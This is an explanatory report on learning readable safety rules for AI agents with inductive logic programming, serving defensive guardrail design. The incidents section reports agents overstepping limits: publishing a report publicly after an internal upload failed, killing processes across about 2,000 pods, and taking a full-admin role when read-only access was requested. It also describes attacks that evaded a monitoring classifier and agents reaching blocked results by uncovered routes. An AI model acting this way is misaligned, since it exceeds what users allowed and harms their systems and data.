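# Learning readable safety rules for AI agents from allowed and forbidden actions with inductive logic programming

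## What is inductive logic programming, and what could it learn from an agent's actions?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning in which the examples, background facts and results are all written in logic. An ILP system produces rules that people can usually read, whereas most machine learning produces a large collection of numbers. Each rule states that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. Researchers have applied ILP to problems such as drug design and protein structure since the field began around 1990. A newer use concerns AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. An ILP system could learn rules that separate allowed actions from forbidden ones, using a record of actions that people have marked as one or the other. Another program could then apply those rules to each new action the agent attempts.

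### Agents and the checks on them

The agents in this report are mostly language models connected to a set of tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. For a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model returns a message to the user. The trace of a run is the sequence of these calls, each recorded with the tool's name, arguments and result. In *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which applied ILP to language-model agents, the trace also includes the time and the state of the environment at each step.

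A guardrail is a check that allows or blocks a call, usually before it runs. Developers mostly rely on handwritten rules, classifiers, or both.

Hand-written rules are fast and predictable, but they match only what their author thought of. A rule against any command containing `rm -rf /`, which erases a disk, does not stop a Python script that deletes the same files. A combination of steps can also be dangerous even when each step is routine. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads stored credentials and then calls an outside service, which may be a theft. People who tire of false alarms also tend to write rules that are far too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of that coding agent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect,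 such as permission to run any Python program.

A classifier judges the call in context. In Claude Code, the classifier is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and its instructions include more than twenty block rules. Anthropic compared it with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineering account, reports a lower block rate for real cases. The classifier let through 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. All of these measurements come from the vendor, and 52 actions is a small sample.

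Anthropic's classifier is a language model that reasons in words and returns a reason with each refusal. The usual complaint that neural classifiers cannot explain why they flag an action, which Ma and colleagues repeat, therefore seems too strong for a model of this kind. Repairing it is harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The company's engineers reworded the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. With a written rule, an engineer can at least find the condition that failed and change it. The hope is that ILP can keep this advantage while deriving the rule from labelled examples instead of one person's foresight.

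### Where ILP came from

*Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton, 1991) described a new research area that combined machine learning with logic programming. In logic programming, a program is a set of logical statements from which a computer draws conclusions. Muggleton (1990) had already used the name as the title of a conference paper.

Part of the motive for inductive logic programming was to reduce the work of writing rules by hand. Muggleton compared several expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the time. XCON, which configured VAX computers, had 8,000 hand-coded rules and needed 30 person-years of maintenance every year. BMT, which configured fire-protection equipment, had 30,000 rules that software had derived from examples, and needed two person-years annually. The comparison is loose because the two systems did different jobs, but anyone who maintains safety rules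 for a changing agent faces the same kind of work.

The software behind BMT learned decision trees, and Muggleton saw three limits in learners of that kind: they could not represent relations between things, use background knowledge beyond a fixed set of attributes for each example, or add new terms to their own vocabulary. *Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994) surveyed the theory and methods developed in response and set out the learning task in the form that most later work follows.

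### The task

Suppose an agent works for an accounting firm with two clients, Alder and Birch. Ann works at Alder and Ben at Birch. The agent has sent four documents, and a reviewer has labelled each call allowed or forbidden.

| Call | Document | Recipient | Recipient outside the firm? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | contract | Ben | yes | forbidden |
| a2 | contract | Ann | yes | allowed |
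| a3 | budget | Ann | yes | forbidden |
| a4 | budget | Ben | yes | allowed |

The background knowledge holds what the firm knows about its clients, along with a record of each call:

```
owned_by(contract, alder).     owned_by(budget, birch).
member_of(ann, alder).         member_of(ben, birch).
sends(a1, contract, ben).      sends(a2, contract, ann).
sends(a3, budget, ann).        sends(a4, budget, ben).
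```

One rule accounts for all four labels:

```
forbidden(A) :- sends(A, D, R), owned_by(D, O), not member_of(R, O).
```

In English, the rule is that an action A is forbidden if A sends a document D to a recipient R, an organisation O owns D, and R is not a member of O. The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The words `forbidden`, `sends`, `owned_by` and `member_of` are predicates, names for properties or relations that are true or false of given things. The capital letters are variables. A variable can stand for anything, but the same letter stands for the same thing throughout the rule, which links the recipient to the owner of this particular document. The word `not` means that the known facts do not prove the statement, so the rule would also block a message to an Alder employee missing from the list.

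A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever all the statements in the set are true. When a rule contains `not`, logic programmers extend entailment to cover whatever follows when every unprovable statement counts as false. To apply the rule to a1, we substitute a1 for A, the contract for D, Ben for R and Alder for O. According to the facts, a1 sends the contract to Ben, and Alder owns the contract. Nothing proves that Ben belongs to Alder, so the facts and the rule together entail `forbidden(a1)`. They do not entail `forbidden(a2)`, because a2's recipient is Ann, who is recorded as a member of Alder.

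The ILP literature speaks of positive and negative examples. Since the concept to learn here is "forbidden", an erased database would be a positive example, which invites confusion. "Forbidden example" will therefore mean a case that the rules should catch, and "allowed example" a case that they should leave alone. The task is then as follows. Given background knowledge B, a set of forbidden examples, a set of allowed examples and a space of permitted rules, find a set of rules H such that

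- B ∪ H ⊨ forbidden(a) for every forbidden example a (H is complete);
- B ∪ H ⊭ forbidden(a) for every allowed example a (H is consistent).

The sign ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". A rule that forbids every `sends` action is complete, but it also forbids a2 and a4. A rule that forbids sending the contract to Ben is consistent but misses a3.

Muggleton and De Raedt add two conditions on B. B alone must not entail all the forbidden examples, since there would then be nothing left to learn, and it must not conflict with the allowed ones. The second condition matters when B includes existing safety rules. In a rule language without `not`, a new rule can only add conclusions, so it cannot unblock an allowed action that an old rule in B blocks. Somebody has to edit or delete the old rule.

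Many hypotheses can satisfy both conditions on H. For example, the list `forbidden(a1). forbidden(a3).` satisfies them but is useless for judging the next call. Muggleton pointed out that infinitely many hypotheses may fit the observations, so a learner needs a criterion from outside logic to choose among them. The common choice is to prefer short hypotheses. With two forbidden examples, this favours the list, which has two parts, over the rule, which has four (one conclusion and three conditions). The list grows with each forbidden example while the rule stays the same length, so the rule is shorter from the fifth example onward. The designer can also exclude rules that mention particular actions by name.

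A learned rule can also fit every example and still cover only part of the concept. In an example from Muggleton and De Raedt, the learner starts with a definition of a grandfather as the father of a parent, but has no definition of "parent". It is told that Henry is Jane's father, that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, and that Henry is a grandfather of both. It infers that X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y. This rule explains every example but leaves out fathers, because no example involved a grandfather on the father's side. A safety rule learned from incidents with email could similarly omit file sharing.

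Real labels also contain mistakes, so a learner required to entail every positive example and no negative ones might find no rules. Most systems therefore look for rules that entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*). Aleph, a well-known system, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

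### Why relations matter

The column "Recipient outside the firm?" contains the same answer four times, so it cannot separate the labels. Neither the document nor the recipient is enough on its own, since Ann may receive the contract but not the budget. A learner that sees only the columns can memorise the forbidden pairs, contract with Ben and budget with Ann, but this does not help when the firm takes on a third client. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning with Individuals and Relations*, explains that the value in a column may be a meaningless name, and that predictions depend on the properties of the thing named and its relations to other things. The rule with variables applies to the new client without retraining, once the firm adds facts about who works for that client and what the client owns.

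An ordinary decision tree could learn the rule at once if somebody added a column headed "recipient belongs to the document's owner", but that person would already have made the discovery that the learner was supposed to make. Adding columns also becomes impractical as relations multiply. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of addition, which a logic program can define in one line but a table would need n³ columns to cover for n numbers.

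The value of this advantage depends on which rules agents need. One example rule in *AutoSpec* blocks a destructive file operation unless the target is a temporary file. Two yes-or-no columns would express that rule equally well. Relations are more useful when permission depends on who owns what, who asked for what, or which earlier step produced the data that a later step sends out.

### Counting the errors

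A miss is a forbidden action that the rules let through, and a false alarm is an allowed action that they block. Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 calls, 20 of them forbidden and 80 allowed. A rule set that blocks 18 of the forbidden calls and 6 of the allowed ones has 2 misses and 6 false alarms.

Precision is the share of blocked calls that were in fact forbidden, here 18/24 = 0.75. Recall is the share of forbidden calls that the rules blocked, 18/20 = 0.90. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

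F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a rule set that does well on only one of them gets a low score. For example, a rule set that blocked all 100 calls would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

F1 has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, although a miss may destroy a production database and a false alarm often means just one more attempt. It also depends on how common forbidden actions are in the test. If the same rules are tested on ten times as many allowed calls, 800 instead of 80, they raise 60 false alarms at the same error rate. Precision falls to 18/78, or 0.23, and F1 to 0.37. Working agents mostly do harmless things, so F1 from a test set with a high share of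 forbidden actions will overstate how well the rules would perform in use. The rates that Anthropic reports avoid this second problem because the company calculates misses as a share of dangerous actions and false alarms as a share of harmless ones. The example rules miss 10% of forbidden actions and wrongly block 7.5% of allowed ones, whatever the mix.

### Learning a rule and enforcing it

ILP is used only to learn the rules. It runs on stored examples, so it need not be fast, and people can inspect the resulting rules before using them. It does not change the language model, which remains as likely as before to propose a forbidden call. A separate program enforces the rules. It intercepts each proposed call, determines which predicates are true of it, and checks whether the rules and facts entail that it is forbidden. If they do not, the call goes ahead unless another safeguard stops it,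 even if the rules simply failed to cover it. Ma and colleagues place their rules in such a layer, alongside the model's own safety training, neural guardrails and a sandbox that isolates what the agent runs.

Good rules can still fail at this stage if the call never reaches the enforcing program. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails. Rules can also fail if the facts they need aren't available before the call runs. A reviewer can see from the finished trace that an upload made a file public, but a guardrail has to infer this beforehand from the call's arguments and the information it already has about the destination.

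Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns the refusal to the model with an instruction to find a safer path, and hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. After a refusal, the agent may take a harmless route or reach the same result through a call that no rule covers. Precision and recall on recorded traces cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the rule was not being applied when the traces were recorded.

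## How does the learner find a rule?

An ILP system finds rules largely by elimination. It tests a set of rules on the labelled examples and, if the set fails, discards every other set that must fail for the same reason. An example with six file operations is small enough to work through by hand.

### Six labelled calls

A coding agent deleted two temporary files, read a user's notes, read the system file `/etc/hosts`, deleted the user's thesis and deleted `/etc/hosts`. A reviewer marked the last two calls as forbidden. The learner may use five predicates, each true or false of a whole call. For example, `outside_temp` is true when the file is outside `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files.

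| Call | Action | Predicates that hold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | delete `/tmp/build.log` | deletes | allowed |
| c2 | delete `/tmp/cache.db` | deletes | allowed |
| c3 | read `/home/mia/notes.txt` | reads, outside_temp, user_file | allowed |
| c4 | read `/etc/hosts` | reads, outside_temp, system_file | allowed |
| c5 | delete `/home/mia/thesis.tex` | deletes, outside_temp, user_file | forbidden |
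| c6 | delete `/etc/hosts` | deletes, outside_temp, system_file | forbidden |

The rule `forbidden(A) :- deletes(A).` blocks both forbidden calls, but it also blocks c1 and c2, so it is too general. Adding rules to a set can only make it block more, so any set containing this rule will also block c1 and c2. The learner can discard all such sets without testing them. It has to keep versions of the rule with more conditions, because an added condition might allow the temporary files to be deleted.

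The rule `forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), system_file(A).` forbids no allowed calls but misses the thesis, so it is too specific. Adding a condition never makes a rule cover more calls, so every longer version of this rule will also miss the thesis, and the learner can rule those versions out as complete answers. The original rule may still be useful alongside another one.

Deleting something outside `/tmp` is what the two forbidden calls have in common, and this rule fits all six labels:

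```
forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), outside_temp(A).
```

So does this pair:

```
forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), system_file(A).
forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), user_file(A).
```

Suppose the agent tries to delete `/mnt/backup/db`, a database backup that is neither a system file nor a user's file. The single rule blocks the call, but the pair allows it. The six labels give no reason to prefer either answer, so the learner chooses the option with fewer literals. A literal is one conclusion or one condition. The single rule has three literals and the pair has six, so the learner chooses the single rule.

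This was partly luck, since short rules are not necessarily cautious. If the log did not include the thesis, "deletes and system_file" would fit the remaining five labels and would also have length three. The learner could then return this rule instead, which would let the agent delete the thesis. More examples would break the tie, and a later section takes up the harder question of how many a learner needs in practice.

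### Popper's loop

In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced Popper, a system that automates this reasoning in a loop. It generates a rule set, tests it, and turns any failure into constraints on what to generate next. They named the system after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

The user first sets the language bias, the limits on which rules the learner may consider. In Popper, the user declares which predicates may appear in conclusions and in conditions, and caps the number of variables, conditions and rules. Popper also requires every argument in a rule to be a variable. This excludes a rule that just lists the forbidden calls, which the learner would otherwise choose because it has only two literals.

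Popper tries the shortest rule sets first. With five predicates there are five rules that have a single condition, and all of them fail:

- `deletes` and `outside_temp` each catch both forbidden calls and block two allowed ones. Popper discards every rule set that contains either rule in this bare form.
- `system_file` and `user_file` each catch one forbidden call and block one allowed call. They are too general and too specific at once, so Popper also discards the rules that add conditions to them.
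- `reads` catches no forbidden call. Popper discards it, its longer versions and any rule set that includes one of them, since dropping the useless rule would leave a shorter set that catches just as much.

Ten rules have two conditions. Earlier failures have already excluded the nine that contain `reads`, `system_file` or `user_file`. For example, Popper never tests "deletes and system_file", because the rule `system_file` alone had already failed to cover the thesis. Popper tests the one remaining rule, "deletes and outside_temp", finds that it fits and stops after six tests in total. Popper goes through the lengths in order and discards only what cannot be a shortest answer, so no shorter rule set within the language bias can fit the labels.

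Popper generates candidates with answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming. The programmer writes facts, choices and constraints, and a solver finds collections of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy all of them. In Popper, each answer set describes one candidate. For example, one fact records that a rule's conclusion is `forbidden`, and another that `deletes` is one of its conditions. Each time a candidate fails, Popper adds a constraint that removes many answer sets at once.

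The tests run in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog can compute with numbers and lists, so a condition could compare a file's size with a limit. Most ASP solvers start by replacing variables with every value they could take, which quickly becomes unmanageable when the values are file sizes or timestamps.

Cropper and Morel tested Popper on toy games, robot strategies and list transformations. Two of the experiments had roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules. They report that the constraints greatly improved learning, and that Popper could substantially outperform existing systems in accuracy and speed. The 2020 version could not cope with wrong labels or write `not` into a rule, and both limits matter for agents. It would have found the previous section's rule about the two clients only if somebody had supplied a ready-made predicate for "is not a member of". `outside_temp` is a ready-made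 negation of this sort.

Popper has since gained a combine stage. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes the loop as generate, test, combine and constrain. Popper saves small rule sets that catch at least one forbidden example and no allowed ones, and a solver then looks for the smallest combination that catches every forbidden example and no allowed ones. Popper therefore has to keep "deletes and system_file" even though it misses the thesis example, because it may be part of that combination.

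Much recent work on speed tries to reduce the number of rules Popper has to search. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space* removes rules by logical preprocessing before the search begins. In our example, this could remove every rule with both `deletes` and `reads` among its conditions, since no call does both. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) also works on Popper and targets duplicate rules, such as the same rule with its variables renamed. The use closest to ours is in robotics, where *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies Popper to demonstrations of a task and uses the learned rules to restrict what a robot's planner may do. Those rules describe how to carry out the task, whereas a guardrail needs rules about what to refuse.

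### Aleph's route from a single example

Aleph, an older system, starts from one forbidden example that its rules do not yet cover. It writes down the most specific rule that would catch this example, known as the bottom clause, and then looks for a better rule among those that use only some of its conditions. For the thesis, the bottom clause lists everything the learner knows about the call:

```
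forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), outside_temp(A), user_file(A).
```

Keeping some, all or none of the three conditions gives eight possible rules. Aleph's default score is catches minus false alarms. The full clause scores 1, `deletes` alone scores 0, and "deletes and outside_temp" scores 2, the highest of the eight. That rule also catches the deletion of `/etc/hosts`, so no forbidden example remains and Aleph stops.

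This is fast because Aleph only considers conditions that hold of one example. Neither `reads` nor `system_file` holds of the thesis deletion, so Aleph never considers them. However, Aleph settles on one rule at a time, which doesn't guarantee that the finished set is the shortest. Cropper and Morel say that systems of this type tend to learn overly specific rules. The method also assumes that new rules never undo what earlier rules achieved. This assumption can fail in languages where one rule's conclusion can appear under `not` in another.

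If `outside_temp` were not provided, Aleph would start from the deletion of the thesis and learn "deletes and user_file". That rule would not cover the deletion of `/etc/hosts`, so Aleph would learn a second rule from that call, "deletes and system_file". Popper would return the same two rules, since no shorter set of rules fits the labels with the four remaining predicates. Both systems' rules would then let the agent delete the database backup, although the same labels produced a rule forbidding it when `outside_temp` was available.

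### ILASP and FastLAS

*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a system that uses the ASP solver for more of the problem. The user writes a mode bias, a form of language bias that states which predicates a rule may use and how it may combine them. ILASP then lists every rule that the mode bias permits and has the solver choose the shortest subset that fits the examples.

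ILASP can learn rules that contain `not`. With our five predicates, each plain or negated, there are 50 rules with one or two conditions. One of them is new and creates a tie:

```
forbidden(A) :- outside_temp(A), not reads(A).
```

Like "deletes and outside_temp", the new rule fits all six labels and has length three. Of the two, only the new rule blocks a call that overwrites a user's file. A richer language can express better rules, but it also gives the learner more candidate rules to choose among using the labels.

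ILASP is a series of algorithms, each of which removes a bottleneck in the one before. ILASP2i handles large numbers of examples by keeping a small working set and adding another example only when the current rules misclassify it. On our six calls, with negation switched off, a run could start with only the thesis in the working set and return `deletes`. The first temporary file contradicts this rule, so it joins the working set. The solver might then return `outside_temp`, which wrongly blocks reading the notes (c3), so c3 joins too. The solver can then find "deletes and outside_temp" from these three examples. The second temporary file never enters the working set because it has the same properties as the first. Law and colleagues report that ILASP2i can be more than 100 times faster than its predecessor on tasks with hundreds of examples. This approach should suit an agent's log, which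 is likely to contain many near-identical calls.

This gain is lost when some labels are wrong. If the learner can ignore an example by accepting a penalty, one contradiction no longer forces it to change the rules, and the working set fills up with similar examples before a change becomes worthwhile. ILASP3 therefore converts an example into conditions on the rule set, such as "include at least one of these rules and none of those", and checks which other examples depend on the same conditions. This conversion takes a lot of computation when the list of rules is long. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) generalizes this approach into a method in which each failure yields constraints that any correct answer must satisfy.

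In the 2020 account, every version of ILASP still begins by writing out the full list of rules. FastLAS, from the same group, instead computes a much smaller list that is guaranteed to contain at least one best answer. Law and colleagues say this list is often many orders of magnitude shorter. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) describes FastLAS as built for tasks with tens of thousands of examples. That is the right order of magnitude for an agent's log, though it is a design aim and not a measurement. FastLAS also lets the user define what counts as the best rule set. A company could, for instance, penalize conditions that are slow to check before a call runs.

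FastLAS is less general than ILASP. The tutorial lists recursion among the features that ILASP has and FastLAS lacks, and *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) draws the same distinction. A recursive rule uses its own conclusion as a condition. For example, a file counts as secret if the agent copied it from a file that counts as secret. Without recursion, a rule can cover a fixed number of successive copies, but not a chain whose length is unknown in advance.

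Recent papers do not settle which system to choose. The robotics paper calls Popper the state of the art in ILP, while *LearnAD* (2026), which learns rules for recognising Alzheimer's disease from brain networks, calls FastLAS the state of the art among learners of answer set programs. For a guardrail, the requirements matter more than these rankings. FastLAS looks like the best first choice for a long log and simple rules, and ILASP for rules that need recursion.

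### What a wrong label costs

Reviewers make mistakes, and a learner that must satisfy every label will write rules to fit the mistakes. Suppose the log has a seventh call, a harmless read of `/mnt/share/menu.txt`, and a reviewer marks it as forbidden by a slip. The file is neither a system file nor a user's file. No rule set with fewer than seven literals fits all seven labels, and one that does is

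```
forbidden(A) :- deletes(A), outside_temp(A).
forbidden(A) :- outside_temp(A), not system_file(A), not user_file(A).
```

The added rule would block every operation on the shared drive, including reads. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) identifies this as a common form of overfitting in ILP, in which the learner adds rules only to cover mislabelled examples.

ILASP's answer is to give each example a penalty, which the learner pays if its rules get that example wrong. It then looks for the rule set with the lowest total cost:

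cost = length of the rules + penalties of the examples they get wrong.

The learner chooses the rule set with the lowest score, which is its length plus a penalty for each example it misclassifies. With a penalty of 2, the rule "deletes and outside_temp" scores 5 because it has length 3 and misclassifies one example. The learner chooses it over the rule set that fits every example, which scores 7. With a penalty of 5, the short rule scores 8, so the learner chooses the larger set, which includes the rule about the shared drive.

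The penalty applies to each label the rules don't match. The extra rule has four literals, so at a penalty of 2 per label, adding it isn't worthwhile for one wrong label, breaks even for two and is worthwhile for three. Scattered labelling mistakes therefore do little harm. But if a reviewer makes the same mistake repeatedly, the learner will learn a rule from it, and it can't distinguish that mistake from a policy at any penalty.

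A penalty can also be infinite. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which uses ILASP to learn task descriptions for reinforcement learning, explains that the learner must then cover the example, however long the rules become. Infinite penalties suit a few labels that several people have checked, such as the label on the deletion of a production database. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) notes that ILASP gives an example an infinite penalty by default, so a user who forgets to set penalties gets rules that fit every error in the log.

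Misses and false alarms need not cost the same. A system called MaxSynth, which Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built on Popper, adds up the length of the rules, the misses and the false alarms. They point out that each part can have its own weight:

cost = α × length + β × misses + γ × false alarms.

Two rule sets might have equal length, but one has a single miss and the other has three false alarms. If all the weights are 1, the learner chooses the set with the miss. If a miss has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, it chooses the set with three false alarms. Weighting the two kinds of error separately corrects one of the faults of F1.

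Weighting misses more heavily also gives more weight to allowed actions mislabelled as forbidden, because the learner counts a miss whenever a rule permits one. In the seven-call example, with a weight of 5 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, the correct rule now totals 3 + 5 = 8 because the menu is mislabelled. The bare rule `outside_temp` has length 2 and blocks two allowed reads, so it totals only 4. The learner would therefore pick it, and the agent could no longer read anything outside `/tmp`. In a real log, hundreds of allowed reads would push this rule's total too high, but the rule set with the shared-drive rule would still total 7, and the learner would prefer it to the correct rule. Anyone who weights misses heavily should therefore check the "forbidden" labels with particular care.

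The weights also determine whether the learner returns any rules. On the original six calls, an empty rule set misses two forbidden calls. If every weight is 1, its total is 2, while the total for "deletes and outside_temp" is 3, so MaxSynth would return the empty set. At these weights, a rule has to catch more forbidden examples than it has literals to beat the empty set, which is a problem when the forbidden examples are rare accidents. With β at 2, the empty set's total rises to 4 and the learner keeps the rule.

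Hocquette and colleagues report that MaxSynth was substantially more accurate than other systems in experiments that included drug design, game playing and program synthesis, and that it coped with up to 30% noise. To handle noise, they had to rebuild Popper's constraints. When labels may be wrong, a rule set that blocks an allowed example might still be the best available, so the learner can discard more general versions of it only when they are bound to score too poorly. The new constraints cut learning times by as much as 99%.

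Adding up errors also works poorly when one label is much more common than the other. In a log with 20 forbidden calls and 10,000 allowed ones, a rule can produce up to 10,000 false alarms but at most 20 misses, so false alarms can dominate the total. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses probability to weigh rule length against errors. Users can specify how much noise they expect, and the method corrects for the balance of examples, a feature that most earlier ILP systems lack, according to the paper. This correction may matter more than speed for agent logs.

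### The size of the search

The six calls needed only six tests because there were five predicates. With 20 yes-or-no predicates, a rule can use each of them plain, negated or not at all. The rules with one, two or three conditions then number

40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,920.

There are about 1.6 × 10¹¹ sets of up to three such rules. With 200 predicates, there are about 10.6 million rules and 2 × 10²⁰ sets. A program that tested a million sets a second would need about two days to test all the sets in the first case and six million years in the second.

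Relations make the number of possible rules grow even faster. Cropper and Morel count p × vᵃ possible conditions for p predicates with a arguments each and v variables. With 20 two-argument predicates and four variables, as in the previous section's client rule, there are 320 possible conditions and about 5.5 million ways to choose up to three of them. With 20 yes-or-no predicates and no negation, there are only 1,350 ways. Many of the 5.5 million are the same rule with its variables renamed, so it helps to remove these copies.

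The systems avoid listing every possible set of rules in different ways. Popper can use a single failed test to rule out many sets at once. Suppose the 20 predicates and their negations are all available as conditions. If a test shows that one of these 40 conditions holds of no forbidden example, Popper can discard the 723 of the 9,920 rules that contain it. This cuts the number of sets by a fifth, from about 163 billion to 130 billion. Aleph takes its conditions from the bottom clause. If eight of the 20 predicates hold of the chosen call, it has only 92 rules with one to three unnegated conditions to consider. FastLAS computes its shorter list of rules before it calls the solver.

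The work still usually increases exponentially with the size of the rule set to be learned, so much of the work of limiting the search is still left to the language bias. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing a suitable bias a major challenge. A narrow bias can exclude the correct rule, as happened when `outside_temp` was missing, and a wide one can make the search too slow to finish.

Long rules are especially hard to learn. Systems that list every rule in advance struggle with rules of more than a few literals, and the version of Popper that combines small rule sets struggles beyond about six. Six literals leave room for five conditions. A careful deletion rule could easily need more, such as that the file is outside `/tmp`, the agent did not create it, nobody has backed it up, and the user did not name it.

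*Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Joiner, a system that builds long rules from short ones that are each too general. On the six calls, `deletes` catches the two forbidden calls and the two deletions of temporary files, and `outside_temp` catches the two forbidden calls and the two reads. Only the forbidden calls match both rules, so joining the two gives the right answer. Joiner keeps short rules that catch some forbidden and some allowed examples, and a solver searches for groups of them whose overlap contains at least one forbidden example and no allowed ones. It can build a rule with six separate conditions by searching only for rules with one condition each. Hocquette and colleagues report learning rules with more than 100 literals this way.

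The method works when a rule splits into parts that share no variables except those in the conclusion. The deletion rule above splits because every condition concerns the same call, but the client rule doesn't, because it links the document to its owner and the owner to the recipient. If a learner separated these conditions, they would no longer have to refer to the same owner and recipient. Joiner therefore has to search for the whole linked rule at once, and the search is as large as the rule's full length requires. This advance therefore helps least with rules about ownership and access, where ILP has the most to offer.

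## Where do examples of allowed and forbidden actions come from?

ILP learns from labelled actions. An agent's users already produce labels whenever they approve or refuse one of its requests, and developers can add more from incident records, deliberate tests and expert demonstrations. These sources differ in how often the labels are wrong and in what the labels leave out.

### Approvals and refusals

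Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so a company could collect the answers as labels at almost no cost. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they seem to read some of what they approve. In the company's experiment with paid testers, about 17% refused a planted dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% refused it after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue.

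A habitual "yes" is weak evidence that a command is safe, because the user would probably have approved a dangerous one too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of all requests but refuse 13.6% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. Out of 100,000 requests, users would approve 97,000, including 86 of the 100 dangerous ones. About 0.09% of approved requests would therefore be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all requests.

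Refusals are only slightly more informative than approvals. In the same example, only 14 of the 3,000 requests that users refuse are dangerous. The other 2,986 are harmless commands that users refuse for another reason, such as wanting the job done differently. A learner that used the answers as labels would treat most of the dangerous commands as allowed examples and thousands of harmless ones as forbidden examples. Penalties for wrong labels would not fix this, because approval fatigue is a systematic error.

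Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own code. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful too. Even if real users refused half of all dangerous commands, the other half would still enter the log as allowed.

Many actions also run without the user being asked. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

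### Incidents and deliberate tests

An incident record usually supplies a more reliable forbidden example, because somebody has looked into what went wrong. Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
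- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

These labels are clear, but a learner needs more than the offending call. It can compare the public upload with the attempted upload to the internal drive, which differs only in its destination. Killing one process is routine, so the log must record how many processes a command would kill. The administrator role would have been allowed if the user had asked for it, so the log must include the user's request. Without these facts, calls with opposite labels can look identical, so no rule can separate them.

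Incident records cover only harm that somebody noticed and wrote up. This limit applies equally to an agent's log and to the aviation reports used in World2Rules, a system covered in a later section.

Deliberate tests can supply examples of accidents that have not happened yet. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested a classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

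Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. The equivalent for an ILP system would be more background facts. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Rules learned only from such attacks might miss the more ordinary case of a well-meaning agent that goes too far.

### Labels on whole runs

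Sometimes a label covers a whole run. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a language model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, where the classifier checks actions.

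Keeping the two scales separate is useful because deleting production data does the same harm whether or not the user requested it, but the two cases may deserve different labels.

Suppose a reviewer marks a run of ten actions as unsafe. If at least one action was at fault, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of culprits. A safe run is more informative, because it clears all ten actions at once. One rule in the background knowledge connects the label on the run to the actions in it:

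```
unsafe(T) :- step(T, A), forbidden(A).
```

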